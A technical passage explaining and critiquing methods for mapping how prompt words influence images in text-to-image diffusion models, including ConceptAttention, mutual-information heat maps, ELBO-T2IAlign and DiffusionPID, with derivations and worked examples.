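In a U-Net, all the maps that DAAM sums for "hat" are computed from the same text vector. In a joint-attention model, that vector changes from layer to layer, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that it carries information about the current state of the image. By the middle of the network, a map for "hat" may therefore show which patches resemble a vector that already contains information about the hat in the image. The map still records attention correctly, but it is no longer clear that the bright patches are responding to the word.

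*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) uses a method called the "T2I Lens" to find out what information text vectors have picked up inside the newer FLUX.2. The method takes the text vectors after a chosen layer, inserts them as the text input of a new generation with an empty prompt, and generates an image from them.

OVAM's shortcut for mapping words outside the prompt also doesn't work in a joint-attention model, because the word vectors change from layer to layer. The key for a new word in layer 12 depends on the information its vector gained in earlier layers. The word would have to pass through the network alongside the image, and adding it to the prompt would change the image.

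### ConceptAttention

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) solved this in *ConceptAttention* by adding extra tokens that attend to the image, while the image does not attend to them. Their method needs no training. They used FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, and only its early layers, which have separate weights for text and image.

The user picks a list of concepts, each a single token, such as "cat", "sky" and "grass". The T5 encoder turns each into a starting vector. In every layer, the method applies the matrices that the model uses for prompt tokens, which gives each concept a query, a key and a value. The concepts then attend to the image tokens and to one another:

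o_c = softmax(q_c [k_x, k_c]ᵀ) [v_x, v_c]

Here x stands for the image tokens, c for the concepts, and the brackets join two lists. The result, o_c, is the concepts' *attention output*, the mixture of values each concept has gathered. It passes through the rest of the layer's text pathway and updates the concept vectors for the next layer. The image and prompt tokens run their usual joint attention without the concepts, so the picture does not change.

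An attention map would now use the weights between concepts and image tokens. Helbling and colleagues instead compare the outputs. They take the dot product of each image token's output o_x with each concept's output and apply a softmax over the concepts:

map = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

Suppose a patch has dot products of 3 with "cat", 1 with "sky" and 0 with "grass". Its values in the three maps are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. For the final maps, Helbling and colleagues average over the last ten of the layers they use.

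Because of the softmax, each map depends on every concept in the list. If "cat" were the only concept, every patch would score 1. Kukleva and colleagues object that the method assumes the user already knows the relevant concepts in the image, when often there is only a phrase describing one object. Their successor, *RefAM*, also runs the phrase through a separate text branch, but returns to using attention weights. It adds filler words such as "a" and "with" to absorb attention from the background, discards the maps for those words and averages the rest.

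### Why outputs may locate objects better

An attention output includes the value vectors that DAAM leaves out. Within one head, the output of patch i is the sum of all the values vⱼ it reads, each multiplied by its weight aᵢⱼ. The comparison with concept c therefore works out as

oᵢ · o_c = Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢⱼ a_cₖ (vⱼ · vₖ)

This is large when the patch and the concept attend to tokens with similar values, even if the tokens differ. Two patches on a cat's back may attend to different parts of the cat. If those parts have similar values, the patches' outputs will resemble each other and the output of a "cat" concept that has also gathered values from the cat. Adding up many values may also smooth out noise in the individual weights. This is a plausible explanation for the sharper maps, but Helbling and colleagues showed the improvement experimentally and did not isolate its cause.

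Value vectors alone located objects much worse than attention weights did, and attention outputs did better than either, so the outputs' advantage seems to come from the information attention gathers. When the concepts could attend to one another but not to the image, the mean IoU fell by about half. A good "cat" map therefore depends on a "cat" vector that already contains information from the image.

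The size of the advantage over attention is less certain. For their baseline, Helbling and colleagues matched text queries with image keys. Shin and colleagues and *Seg4Diff* later found this text-to-image pairing weaker than image-to-text. A fairer test would compare outputs with image-to-text weights from well-chosen layers.

Using the outputs also doesn't fix DAAM's failure to measure influence. An image token's output mixes contributions from every word and every other patch, and the dot product measures only how similar that mixture is to the concept's output.

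### What a concept map explains

Helbling and colleagues claim that their method produces "high-quality saliency maps that precisely locate textual concepts within images". They also write that the maps shed light on how a diffusion model "sees" an image, and they describe the model's features as "highly interpretable" in their title. Their tests can support the claim about location. The tests also support a modest version of the claim about features, namely that the model's internal vectors distinguish a cat from the grass around it clearly enough for a dot product to pick out the cat.

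Helbling and colleagues present the problem as one of hidden decisions the model makes between prompt and picture, but their maps don't show those decisions. Like "mouth" in the OVAM example, a concept token has no effect on the image, however sharp its map. This is true even when the prompt contains the same word, because the map belongs to the added copy. Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs, adding noise before passing them through the network. No prompt had produced the objects in those photographs, so the tests could not have detected a prompt's influence.

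*Seg4Diff* gives another reason not to assume that a token caused an object to appear just because its attention map outlines the object cleanly. When *Seg4Diff* replaces the whole prompt with padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own, the maps of individual padding tokens still cover coherent objects and parts, and different padding positions specialise in different regions. The network evidently groups patches into objects even without a word for each.

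Attention in these models is somewhat related to whether an object appears. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that when an object was missing from a finished FLUX.1 image, the map for its word tended to be scattered in early denoising steps. For a prompt about a child among building blocks, the map for the blocks was already diffuse at step 5, and the finished picture had no blocks. They trained a small network to predict image quality from such maps. Accurate prediction doesn't show that scattered attention causes objects to go missing, because if no blocks are forming in the latent, the word has no compact region to match.

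During the early steps, Lv and colleagues multiplied the attention scores between image queries and text keys by a factor above one, which shifts attention from the image to the prompt. As they raised the factor for the prompt "a brown backpack and a blue horse", the brown backpack became more distinct. The image-to-text block therefore affects what the model draws, but the factor applies to the whole prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate the influence of "backpack" from that of "brown" or "horse".

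## Mutual information maps

All the maps so far come from inside the attention layers, so someone has to choose which weights or outputs to use, and choose again for each new denoiser design. Kong and colleagues (ICLR 2024) instead used the denoiser's predictions. They gave the denoiser the same noisy picture twice, with and without a piece of text, and measured how much the prediction changed. The change, added up over all noise levels, estimates how much information the text carries about the picture.

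### Mutual, pointwise and conditional information

Let p(x) be the probability of a picture x when we know nothing about its caption, and p(x | y) its probability once we know the caption y. The *pointwise information* between the two is

i(x; y) = log p(x | y) − log p(x)

If the caption makes the picture eight times as probable, i(x; y) is log 8, which is 2.08 nats (natural logarithm) or 3 bits (base 2). It is negative if the caption makes the picture less probable, as when a photograph of a cat is captioned "dog". Kong and colleagues call such a pair "misinformative". *Mutual information* (MI) is the average of i(x; y) over all the pairs of picture and caption that occur together, and is never negative.

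To study one word, we split the prompt into the word y and the remaining text c. The pointwise version of *conditional mutual information* (CMI) is

i(x; y | c) = log p(x | y, c) − log p(x | c)

For the prompt "a woman in a hospital bed", the conditional mutual information between "bed" and a photograph compares the photograph's probability given the whole prompt with its probability given the prompt without "bed". Adding this to the mutual information between the rest of the prompt and the photograph gives the mutual information for the whole prompt.

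A diffusion model doesn't output p(x), only predictions of noise. But the size of its prediction errors is enough to recover the probability.

### From denoising error to probability

Dividing the noisy picture aₜ·x + bₜ·ε by its noise weight gives

z = √γ·x + ε

where γ = aₜ²/bₜ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, γ is about 0.085 at level 500, where noise already dominates. Let E(γ) be the smallest average squared error with which any method can recover x from z. In 2005, Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, proved that the information z carries about x grows with γ at half that rate:

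dI(x; z)/dγ = ½ E(γ)

The result holds for any distribution of x with finite variance, with information measured in nats. The proof works by raising γ by a tiny amount δ, which is equivalent to receiving a second, very faint copy of x. This second copy adds information equal to δ/2 times E(γ), the variance left in x after seeing the first copy.

This is a statement about averages, and attribution needs one about a particular picture. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, supplied it. They replaced the mutual information with a divergence, which measures how much the noisy copies of one picture x differ in distribution from the noisy copies of all pictures. Its rate of growth is half of E(x, γ), the error of the best possible denoiser on x alone. At γ = 0 there is only noise and the divergence is zero. Integrating from there gives

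−log p(x) = ½ ∫ E(x, γ) dγ + constant

So a picture that is hard to denoise is improbable. The integral as written is infinite for continuous pixel values. The earlier paper by Kong and colleagues subtracts the error curve of a Gaussian distribution inside the integral, which leaves a finite remainder.

The same formula holds for a denoiser that also receives the caption. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

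i(x; y) = ½ ∫ [E(x, γ) − E(x, γ | y)] dγ

The average of this over all pairs is half the area between two error curves, which is how *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents it.

### A case that works out by hand

Suppose the "picture" is a single number x from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and that knowing y reduces the variance to 1/4. Guo and colleagues give the lowest possible error for variance 1 as 1/(1 + γ). For variance 1/4, it is 1/(4 + γ).

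| γ | Error without y | Error with y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0096 | 0.0003 |

Half the area between the curves is

½ ∫ [1/(1 + γ) − 1/(4 + γ)] dγ = ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69 nats = 1 bit

This is correct because a variance of 1/4 means a standard deviation of 1/2, and halving the standard deviation of a Gaussian takes one bit of information.

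Stable Diffusion's noise levels cover a huge range of γ, so Kong and colleagues integrate over α = ln γ instead. They also use errors in the predicted noise, which are √γ times as large as errors in the predicted picture. The two changes cancel because dγ = γ dα and a squared noise error is γ times the squared picture error. The information is therefore half the area between the noise-error curves plotted against α.

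In the Gaussian example, the gap between the noise-error curves peaks at 0.33 when γ is 2 and is below 0.01 at both γ = 0.01 and γ = 1,000. Other distributions follow the same pattern. Most of the information comes from intermediate noise levels, because even a denoiser with a caption can do little when the noise is very strong, and the picture is visible without a caption when the noise is very weak.

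### Two estimators with the same average

Write u for the noise that the denoiser predicts without the text and v for the noise it predicts with it. The *standard* estimator follows directly from the derivation:

standard = ½ ∫ average of (|ε − u|² − |ε − v|²) dα

Here ε is the noise actually added, and the average runs over many random draws of it. The *orthogonal* estimator omits ε:

orthogonal = ½ ∫ average of |u − v|² dα

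The standard estimator is a small difference between two large, noisy numbers, and it can be negative. The orthogonal estimator avoids negative values because it is a square. Kong and colleagues found that it gave smoother curves, and they used it for their heat maps.

To see why the two agree on average, write the error without text as ε − u = (ε − v) + (v − u) and square it:

|ε − u|² = |ε − v|² + |v − u|² + 2(ε − v)·(v − u)

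The estimators agree if the last term averages to zero. For a given noisy picture and caption, both predictions are fixed, so v − u is a constant. Many combinations of clean picture and noise could have produced that noisy picture, and the best prediction v is the average of ε over all of them. The error ε − v therefore averages to zero, and so does its product with the constant v − u, a result known as the *orthogonality principle*. If the error pointed in the direction of v − u on average, moving v in that direction would improve the prediction, so v would not be the best one.

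The proof averages over all the clean pictures that fit a noisy one, so the two estimators can still differ for a single picture. In the Gaussian case, suppose the caption implies that x is around 1, with a standard deviation of 1/2. If x is 1, the standard estimator gives 1.19 nats and the orthogonal estimator gives 0.66. If x is 0, the caption is misleading. The standard estimator then gives −1.31 nats, while the orthogonal estimator gives 2.16, more than three times its value for the accurate caption.

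The orthogonal estimator measures how far the text moves the prediction, whether or not the prediction becomes more accurate. That makes it a questionable test of whether a caption fits a photograph. It may be an advantage for attribution, because a word that makes the prediction less accurate still influences it.

Guidance also amplifies the difference v − u. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several equivalent forms of the calculation, including one that involves a gradient. For an ideal denoiser, v − u is, apart from its sign, the gradient of log p(y | z), the log-probability of the caption given the noisy picture. A cell is therefore bright in an orthogonal map if small changes to it would make the caption much more or less probable. Tang and colleagues had rejected gradients of the output pixels as requiring too much computation, but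 this gradient needs no backward pass.

### Splitting the total over the picture

A squared length is a sum of squares, one for each coordinate. Kong and colleagues use this to turn the total into a map. The share of coordinate j is

iⱼ = ½ ∫ average of (uⱼ − vⱼ)² dα

The standard estimator also splits into one share per coordinate. The orthogonality proof holds for each coordinate separately, so the two maps also agree on average. Stable Diffusion's latent has four coordinates in each cell, and adding their shares gives one value per cell.

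Unlike DAAM's maps, these have units. Kong and colleagues show their word-swap and word-removal examples on a colour scale that ends at 0.15 bits per pixel, so a word that adds almost nothing produces an almost blank map. (The total printed on each of these maps comes from the standard estimator, so it can be negative even though no cell is.)

The term "bits per pixel" is slightly misleading, since Kong and colleagues calculate the values on the coarser latent grid and then enlarge the result by bilinear interpolation. The decoder also blends neighbouring cells when it produces the picture, so changing one cell can alter pixels outside its block.

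The split also depends on the coordinates used to describe the picture. Suppose a picture has two pixels and a word shifts the prediction for each of them by 1. The squared shifts add up to 2, and each pixel gets half. We could also describe the picture by its overall brightness and its contrast, using perpendicular axes of the same scale. The word then shifts brightness by √2 and contrast by 0, so the total is still 2 but brightness gets all of it. Nothing in information theory favours one description over the other, so splitting the total by location is a choice, though the obvious one for a heat map.

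Pan and colleagues found a related effect when they changed the representation. They measured the noise levels at which a class label, an object's outline and its edges become informative. When the diffusion model works on pixels, the outline contributes at higher noise levels than the label. In latents from DINOv2, a network trained to recognise visual content, the label comes first. These profiles cover noise levels instead of locations, and each representation had its own generator, so this isn't a direct test of the maps. But the distribution over locations probably depends on the representation too.

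The most serious problem is that a location's share depends on how many other locations carry the same information. Suppose two pixels are always identical, and each follows the Gaussian example. The word gives 1 bit about either pixel alone and also 1 bit about the pair, because the second pixel adds nothing new. The split divides that bit equally, so each pixel gets half a bit. With 100 identical pixels, each would get a hundredth of a bit, although the word would still give 1 bit about each.

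Kong and colleagues note that their maps emphasise fine details, including an elephant's eyes, ears and tusks. They reasonably suggest that some parts of an object are more informative than others. Real pictures also contain many neighbouring cells that are nearly identical, such as those in a clear sky or on an elephant's flank. These cells share information, which may also contribute to the effect by making large uniform areas look dim.

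A location can also get a share when the word is uninformative about that location on its own. Imagine a picture of two socks, each equally likely to be black or white, and a caption from which we learn only whether they match. The caption provides 1 bit about the pair, and by symmetry each sock gets half of it, but the colour of either sock alone is as uncertain as before. A bright cell in such a map means that the word changes the denoiser's prediction there, given the rest of the noisy picture.

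### A word alone and a word in context

MI and CMI maps of the same word measure different things and use different pairs of denoiser predictions. For MI, the denoiser runs once with the word as its entire prompt and once with an empty prompt. For CMI, it runs once with the full caption and once with the caption minus the word.

One of Kong and colleagues' photographs shows an aircraft, and its caption contains both "airplane" and "turboprop". The MI map for "airplane" highlights the aircraft, but the CMI map does not, because "turboprop" already implies an airplane. In other photographs, the CMI map picks out the object better than the MI map, since subtracting the context removes much of the background.

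Kong and colleagues compared total MI and total CMI on 100 pairs of picture and caption, covering ten kinds of object. The two were strongly correlated for these nouns, at 0.89. For 70 words of other types (ten each of verbs, numbers, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions), the correlation was only 0.17. CMI was close to zero for most of these words, while MI was consistently higher.

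Kong and colleagues conclude that abstract words are largely redundant with their context, and that MI is better at capturing what such words convey. The first conclusion is plausible, since deleting "with" from a caption rarely changes its meaning, but the second is harder to accept on this evidence. Computing MI for a preposition requires running the denoiser on a prompt that contains only that preposition, which is unlike most captions in its training data. Some of the resulting change in the denoiser's output may come from the odd prompt, or from having any prompt at all, rather than from the word's meaning. They also judge the maps for adjectives and adverbs intuitively plausible, but they had no outlines to check them against.

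### When the denoiser is not optimal

The derivation requires the best possible denoiser, and real networks fall short of it. A network's average error can only be larger than the minimum, so a single log-likelihood estimate makes pictures look less probable than they are. The difference between two such estimates, however, can be too high or too low. In the Gaussian example, the errors at γ = 0 should be 1 without the text and 0.25 with it, a gap of 0.75. If the network's error is 0.1 too high without the text, the gap grows to 0.85, and if it is 0.1 too high with the text, the gap shrinks to 0.65. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge.

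The orthogonal estimator has its own problem, since its cross term vanishes only if v is optimal. If a word carries no information about the image but still slightly changes the network's prediction, the estimator squares that change and counts it as information.

Yu and colleagues tested both estimators on artificial data for which the true MI is known. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, mostly with low MI, the orthogonal version succeeded on 37, or 39 when they tailored the noise levels to each task. When they raised the true MI to between 10 and 15, the orthogonal estimates were too low, and the standard estimator with tailored noise levels was the most accurate. They attribute the low estimates to networks smoothing out their predictions, which makes two learned predictions lie closer together than the two ideal ones.

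These results support the method on tasks where the true MI is known, but the largest of those tasks had 100 dimensions in total, and Yu and colleagues trained small networks specially for them. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 dimensions, and nobody knows the true MI between photographs and captions.

Pan and colleagues trace much of the trouble to low noise levels, where the errors are tiny and give the network little to learn from, so it performs worse than it should. Small excesses in error, multiplied by the enormous range of γ at that end, can inflate the integral or stop it from converging. They therefore fit a smooth curve to the gap over the range where they trust it, and extend the curve to the rest. When they instead fitted the two error curves separately and subtracted the fits, they got estimates of around −100,000 nats.

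### Noise levels, cost and access

Kong and colleagues avoid the extremes by restricting α to the range from −5 to 7. At −5, the picture has a weight of only 0.08 in the mixture, and at 7 the noise has a weight of 0.03. They draw values of α at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 1, so that most fall where they expect the information to be. They then divide each result by the probability density of drawing that α, so that values near the centre don't count for too much just because they are drawn more often. Their heat maps usually use 100 values of α.

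Maps from single noise levels matched objects best near the peak of the error curve. With less noise, the highlighted cells became sparse, and with more noise, the map became chaotic. Relying on a single level is therefore unreliable, because the peak's location varies between pictures and can't be predicted.

An MI or CMI map for one word takes two predictions at each noise level, or 200 runs of the denoiser for 100 levels. Generating a picture in 30 steps with guidance takes 60 runs. CMI maps for all the words in a ten-word prompt take about 1,100 runs, because the full-prompt predictions can be reused. DAAM gets all its maps from a single generation. However, the noise levels don't depend on one another, so the runs for MI and CMI maps can be done in parallel, whereas the steps of a generation must be done in order.

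Mutual information maps don't require access to the attention weights, and Kong and colleagues suggest that the method may suit models that users can reach only through an online interface. But the interface would have to accept a noisy latent and return the predicted noise, so the method wouldn't work with one that returns only finished images.

The method needs only the model's predictions, so it is easier to apply to diffusion transformers than DAAM is. Stable Diffusion 3 has a different training target, but multiplying the change in its output by 1 − t gives the change in predicted noise. Pan and colleagues applied the same theory to several diffusion transformers. They measured labels, outlines and edges, averaged over many images, so their results don't show how well maps for individual words work on these models. The theory also assumes training to minimise squared error. If developers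 have since tuned a model to please human raters or to generate images in a few steps, the difference v − u still shows how the text changes the prediction, but its square may no longer measure information.

Two features of the set-up limit what the maps can explain about a generated picture. The noisy inputs are made by adding fresh noise to the finished picture, so they are not the latents from the original generation. The predictions are also made without guidance, while most pictures people see are generated with it. Experiments are needed to test whether CMI still predicts what happens when someone deletes a word from the prompt.

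### Matching pictures with captions

Before drawing any maps, Kong and colleagues tested the total for a whole picture. They used a benchmark called ARO, in which a program must tell a photograph's true caption from versions with the words rearranged, such as "a boy sitting on a chair" and "a chair sitting on a boy". They picked the caption with the highest orthogonal information under Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared this method with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that scores how well a picture and a caption match and has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.1.

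The information score was correct on 69.1% of the benchmark's tests of relations between objects, which use photographs from Visual Genome. OpenCLIP was correct on 51.4%, and guessing would give 50%. The information score also did better on attributes (72.0% against 64.6%) and on two sets with five captions to choose from, where guessing would give 20% (40.1% against 32.8%, and 49.3% against 40.5%).

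The published average of 69.1% matches the result of giving each type of relation equal weight, so that "using", with 19 cases, counts as much as "to the left of", with 7,741. Weighting the listed relations by their number of cases gives about 56%, compared with just over 50% for OpenCLIP. The weighted figure is lower mainly because 15,482 of the 23,937 cases concern "to the left of" or "to the right of", where the score was right 51.2% and 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

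The gains come mostly from verbs such as "wearing" (84.1% against 44.9%) and "sitting on" (78.9% against 49.7%). For many of these, a reader can reject the wrong caption without seeing the picture because it describes something implausible, such as a chair sitting on a boy. The orthogonal score might also favor the right caption regardless of the picture, if a nonsensical caption changes the prediction less than a sensible one. This wouldn't work for "left" and "right", since either order makes sense. Kong and colleagues describe the improvements as mostly "low-hanging fruits".

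DiffITM, an earlier method that picks the caption with the smallest denoising error, scored only 50.0% on the relations. The error without a caption is the same for every candidate, so DiffITM in effect ranks captions by the standard estimator, apart from how the noise levels are weighted. The comparison suggests that the choice of estimator matters a lot in practice.

Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, used the same squared difference to judge generated pictures, computing it during generation. They generated 50 pictures for each of 700 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and ranked each prompt's pictures by mutual information. They then compared the order of the 1st, 25th and 50th pictures with the orders given by two established measures of how well a picture fits its prompt. The rank correlations were 0.40 and 0.68, though pictures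 so far apart in the ranking should be fairly easy to order.

Wang and colleagues also showed 46 people the top-ranked picture from each measure and let them choose as many as they liked. They chose the information score's top picture 69.1% of the time (coincidentally the same as the ARO figure), compared with 73.5% and 52.2% for the other two. So the total at least roughly tracks how well a picture fits its prompt, but none of these tests checks how that total is divided among locations.

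### Using likelihood to correct attention maps

In June 2025, Zhou and colleagues combined the two families of maps in ELBO-T2IAlign, which takes locations from attention and uses likelihood only to set how much to brighten each object's map. "ELBO" stands for evidence lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood and can be computed from denoising errors.

Suppose a photograph shows a person and a small sink. The method computes a likelihood score for the photograph given each name alone by averaging the denoising errors over 20 noise levels. If the photograph is more probable given "person", Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that too many pixels will be assigned to "person". They therefore strengthen the "sink" map relative to the "person" map before assigning each pixel to an object.

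Because p(x) is the same for both names, the difference between their log-likelihoods equals the difference in pointwise information, i(x; "person") − i(x; "sink"). But the method then rescales the candidates' scores so that the lowest and highest always take the same two values. With only two objects, the correction is therefore equally strong whether their likelihoods are almost the same or far apart.

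Even so, the correction improved the overlap with hand-drawn outlines on all six models tested, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.5. Using the same fixed score for every object did worse, so the likelihoods help. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, processing a photograph with ten kinds of object takes about 4 seconds on one graphics card. This is much faster than computing ten full information maps, because there are only 20 noise levels and no per-word context to remove.

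The likelihood score is a single number for the whole picture, so it can't show where an object is. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a woman sits near a table with a glass on it. The attention map for "glass" shows no response, so the correction has nothing to strengthen and the glass stays missing from the result.

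## Several words acting on one region

Per-word maps work best when each word affects its own region of the image, but several words often affect the same region. In "a woman in a hospital bed", "bed" adds almost nothing to "hospital". In "he swung a baseball bat", "bat" alone could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and "baseball" determines which. When two words' maps are both bright over the same object, the maps don't show whether the words duplicate each other or depend on each other.

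### Overlapping regions

Tang and colleagues used DAAM in 2022 to measure how much the regions of different words overlap in Stable Diffusion 2.0. They generated an image for each of 1,000 photo captions, used a parser to find grammatical dependencies between words, and compared the thresholded regions of 8,000 word pairs. Besides the IoU, they computed how much of each word's region lies inside the other's. For verbs and their objects, 75.6% of the object's region lay inside the verb's, and 46.3% of the verb's region lay inside the object's. The verb's region is usually larger, perhaps because verbs also describe an object's surroundings.

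Pairs of words that refer to the same thing overlapped most, with a mean IoU of 66.6%. Nouns joined by "and", such as "cat and dog", had a mean IoU of 38.2%, which is lower than the 47.5% for pairs of unrelated words. Tang and colleagues attribute the overlap between joined nouns partly to *entanglement*, a failure to keep two concepts apart, because it is far above zero. The value for unrelated words is the right baseline, not zero. DAAM's threshold probably contributes to this high baseline, since it gives even a weakly attended comma a region of its own.

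Their next experiment had a better comparison group. They wrote 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". About half paired two nouns from the same category (*co-hyponyms*), such as two wild animals, and the rest paired nouns from different categories, such as "a cake and a bus". Annotators marked which of 28 objects they could see in each image.

| | Similar nouns | Dissimilar nouns |
|---|---|---|
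| Images with both objects | 52% | 61% |
| Mean IoU of the two words' regions | 46.7% | 22.9% |

Both objects appeared much less often when the two nouns' maps overlapped heavily. When the IoU was 0.4 or less, both appeared in 71.7% to 77.5% of images, depending on whether the nouns were similar. When it was 0.6 or more, both appeared in only 9.8% to 36%.

Objects could merge because their words attend to the same place, but the overlap could also be a result of the merging, since the maps come from the same run as the picture. If the model draws only a giraffe, the features in the picture most similar to the word "zebra" are the giraffe's, so the two words' maps would overlap because the zebra is missing. Similar nouns also overlapped more than dissimilar ones when both objects did appear, so some overlap reflects the similarity of the words rather than a failed picture.

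### A broad map that was right

In the photo captions, adjectives tended to have larger regions than the nouns they describe. Tang and colleagues had expected the opposite, since an object should contain its attributes. They examined this with the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". The map for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel, and the shed did not look clean. They then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden", holding all the cross-attention maps fixed to keep the layout the same. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden".

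Two other prompts gave similar results. A ball rolled down rugged ground when the prompt called it "bumpy", down flatter ground when it was "smooth" and through blades of grass when it was "spiky". Changing the colour of a car also tinted the street behind it. Tang and colleagues suggest measuring that tint but report no measurements, so the evidence is example images for three prompts.

Even so, swapping a word tests what that word affects, and here the broad map was right about the word's influence. Scoring it against an outline of the shovel would have counted it as wrong. Suppose the shovel covers 100 cells, the map for "rusty" covers those and 300 cells of the shed, and changing the adjective alters all 400. The map's IoU with the shovel is only 0.25. A map confined to the shovel would score 1 but miss 300 of the cells that changed.

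The experiment shows that the adjective affects the background, as its map indicates, but not that the effect travels through the attention weights in that map. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so replacing "rusty" also changes the vectors for "shovel" and "shed". With the attention weights fixed, the new adjective could still change the shed through the vector for "shed". The experiment also doesn't show that the model made a mistake in every case. Tang and colleagues note that a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty place, and whether the spread is unwanted depends on what the user wants.

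### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition* (PID) is an attempt to describe overlap and dependence between words in terms of information. It divides what two words tell us about a picture into four parts. The *redundant* part, r, is information that either word would provide alone. Each word also has a *unique* part, u₁ or u₂, that the other lacks. The *synergistic* part, s, is available only from the two words together, as with "baseball" and "bat". If i stands for information about the picture, then

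i(word 1) = r + u₁

i(word 2) = r + u₂

i(both) = r + u₁ + u₂ + s

Suppose word 1 carries 3 bits alone, word 2 carries 2 bits alone, and together they carry 4. These measurements give three equations for four unknowns, so they don't determine the answer:

| Redundant | Unique to word 1 | Unique to word 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

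If no part can be negative, the redundancy can be anything from 1 to 2 bits. Word 2 may therefore contribute anything from 0 to 1 bit of its own, depending on how we define redundancy.

Conditional mutual information does not require this choice. Once word 2 is known, word 1 adds 4 − 2 = 2 bits in every row, because this quantity is always the sum of word 1's unique information and the synergistic information. The information in a word alone is always the sum of its unique information and the redundant information. PID aims to split these sums into their parts, which requires a definition of redundancy that cannot be derived from the measurements.

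### How DiffusionPID defines redundancy

*DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) computes maps of the four parts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. It estimates the information values with the method of Kong and colleagues and takes its definition of redundancy from a 2018 proposal by Finn and Lizier. The motivation for this definition is that two words can carry equal amounts of different information.

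The definition starts from the surprise of each word, h = −log p(y), which is large for rare words. Seeing the picture reduces this surprise by i, the information the word and picture share, and leaves h − i. Redundancy is the smaller surprise before seeing the picture minus the smaller surprise after seeing it:

r = min(h₁, h₂) − min(h₁ − i₁, h₂ − i₂)

Stable Diffusion doesn't provide the probability of a word, so Zawar and colleagues used the probability that the language model BERT gives the word when filling in a blank with no text around it. The result therefore depends on a second model that has never processed the picture.

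In the example with 3 and 2 bits, suppose BERT gives both words a surprise of 10 bits. The redundancy is then 10 − min(7, 8) = 3 bits, the unique parts are 0 and −1 bits, and the synergy is 2 bits. If the 2-bit word is more common, with a surprise of 8 bits, the redundancy is 8 − min(7, 6) = 2 bits. Under this definition, the redundancy for these two words is always between 2 and 3 bits, which excludes most of the range in the table above. The definition also sometimes makes a unique part negative.

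Under this definition, the word that BERT considers more likely also never has a positive unique part, whatever the picture shows. If h₁ is the smaller surprise, then r is at least h₁ − (h₁ − i₁) = i₁, so the unique part of word 1, i₁ − r, cannot be positive.

For maps, the consequences are more serious. Zawar and colleagues apply the formula at each location, where a word typically carries a small fraction of a bit, while the surprises of two words can easily differ by several bits. Suppose "bed" has a surprise of 10 bits and "mattress" one of 13. At some location, "bed" carries 0.10 bits and "mattress" only 0.02. The formula gives

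r = 10 − min(9.90, 12.98) = 0.10

This is all the information in "bed", although "mattress" carries only a fifth as much. The same happens at every location unless the difference in information is larger than the difference in surprise. When it happens everywhere, the redundancy map for the pair is identical to the ordinary mutual information map for "bed", and the synergy map is the conditional map for "bed" given "mattress". Unless BERT assigns the two words almost equal probabilities, the published formula therefore relabels existing maps instead of separating shared information from the rest.

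Zawar and colleagues also define a conditional version, which holds the rest of the prompt fixed and uses word probabilities in that context. They found its maps slightly better localised. This version uses the same formula for redundancy, so the same objections apply.

### What the DiffusionPID experiments found

Zawar and colleagues collected several sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Size | Part of interest |
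|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, such as "bed" and "mattress" | 132 prompts | Redundancy |
| Similar nouns from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs | 197 pairs | Redundancy |
| Similar nouns from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations | 798 pairs | Redundancy |
| Words with two meanings, such as "bat" | 242 prompts | Synergy |
| Occupation with gender | 376 prompts | Redundancy |
| Occupation with ethnicity | 752 prompts | Redundancy |

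They give numerical summaries only for the two occupation sets. For the other sets, they show example images but don't report how often the maps behaved as expected.

Some examples are suggestive. The redundancy map for "bed" and "mattress" covers the bed. When the model fused a cat and an elephant into one animal, redundancy was high over the fused features. Synergy between "bowl" and its context was high when the model drew the right kind of bowl, and low when a prompt called a coworker a "mole" and the model drew the animal. Zawar and colleagues say that high redundancy explains why the model drops one of two similar objects. But the overlap could again result from the failure, since two words can hardly correspond to separate objects when the picture contains only one.

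Zawar and colleagues compare their redundancy maps with overlaps between the two words' maps from DAAM, MI and CMI. These overlaps look sparse and often miss the object, but they include only locations that score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average for both words. A cut-off this strict would make almost any overlap map sparse, so the images don't show that PID is better than the methods it builds on. Zawar and colleagues also removed words they had identified as redundant and found that the image changed little, but they report these tests as examples too.

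The occupation experiments used prompts such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". Redundancy was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the whole set. It was 0.871 between "doctor" and "male" but 0.090 between "doctor" and "female". For "teacher", it was 0.098 with "male" and 0.419 with "female". The average over all 188 occupations was 0.286 for "male" and 0.194 for "female". Zawar and colleagues conclude that the model is biased against generating women in any occupation.

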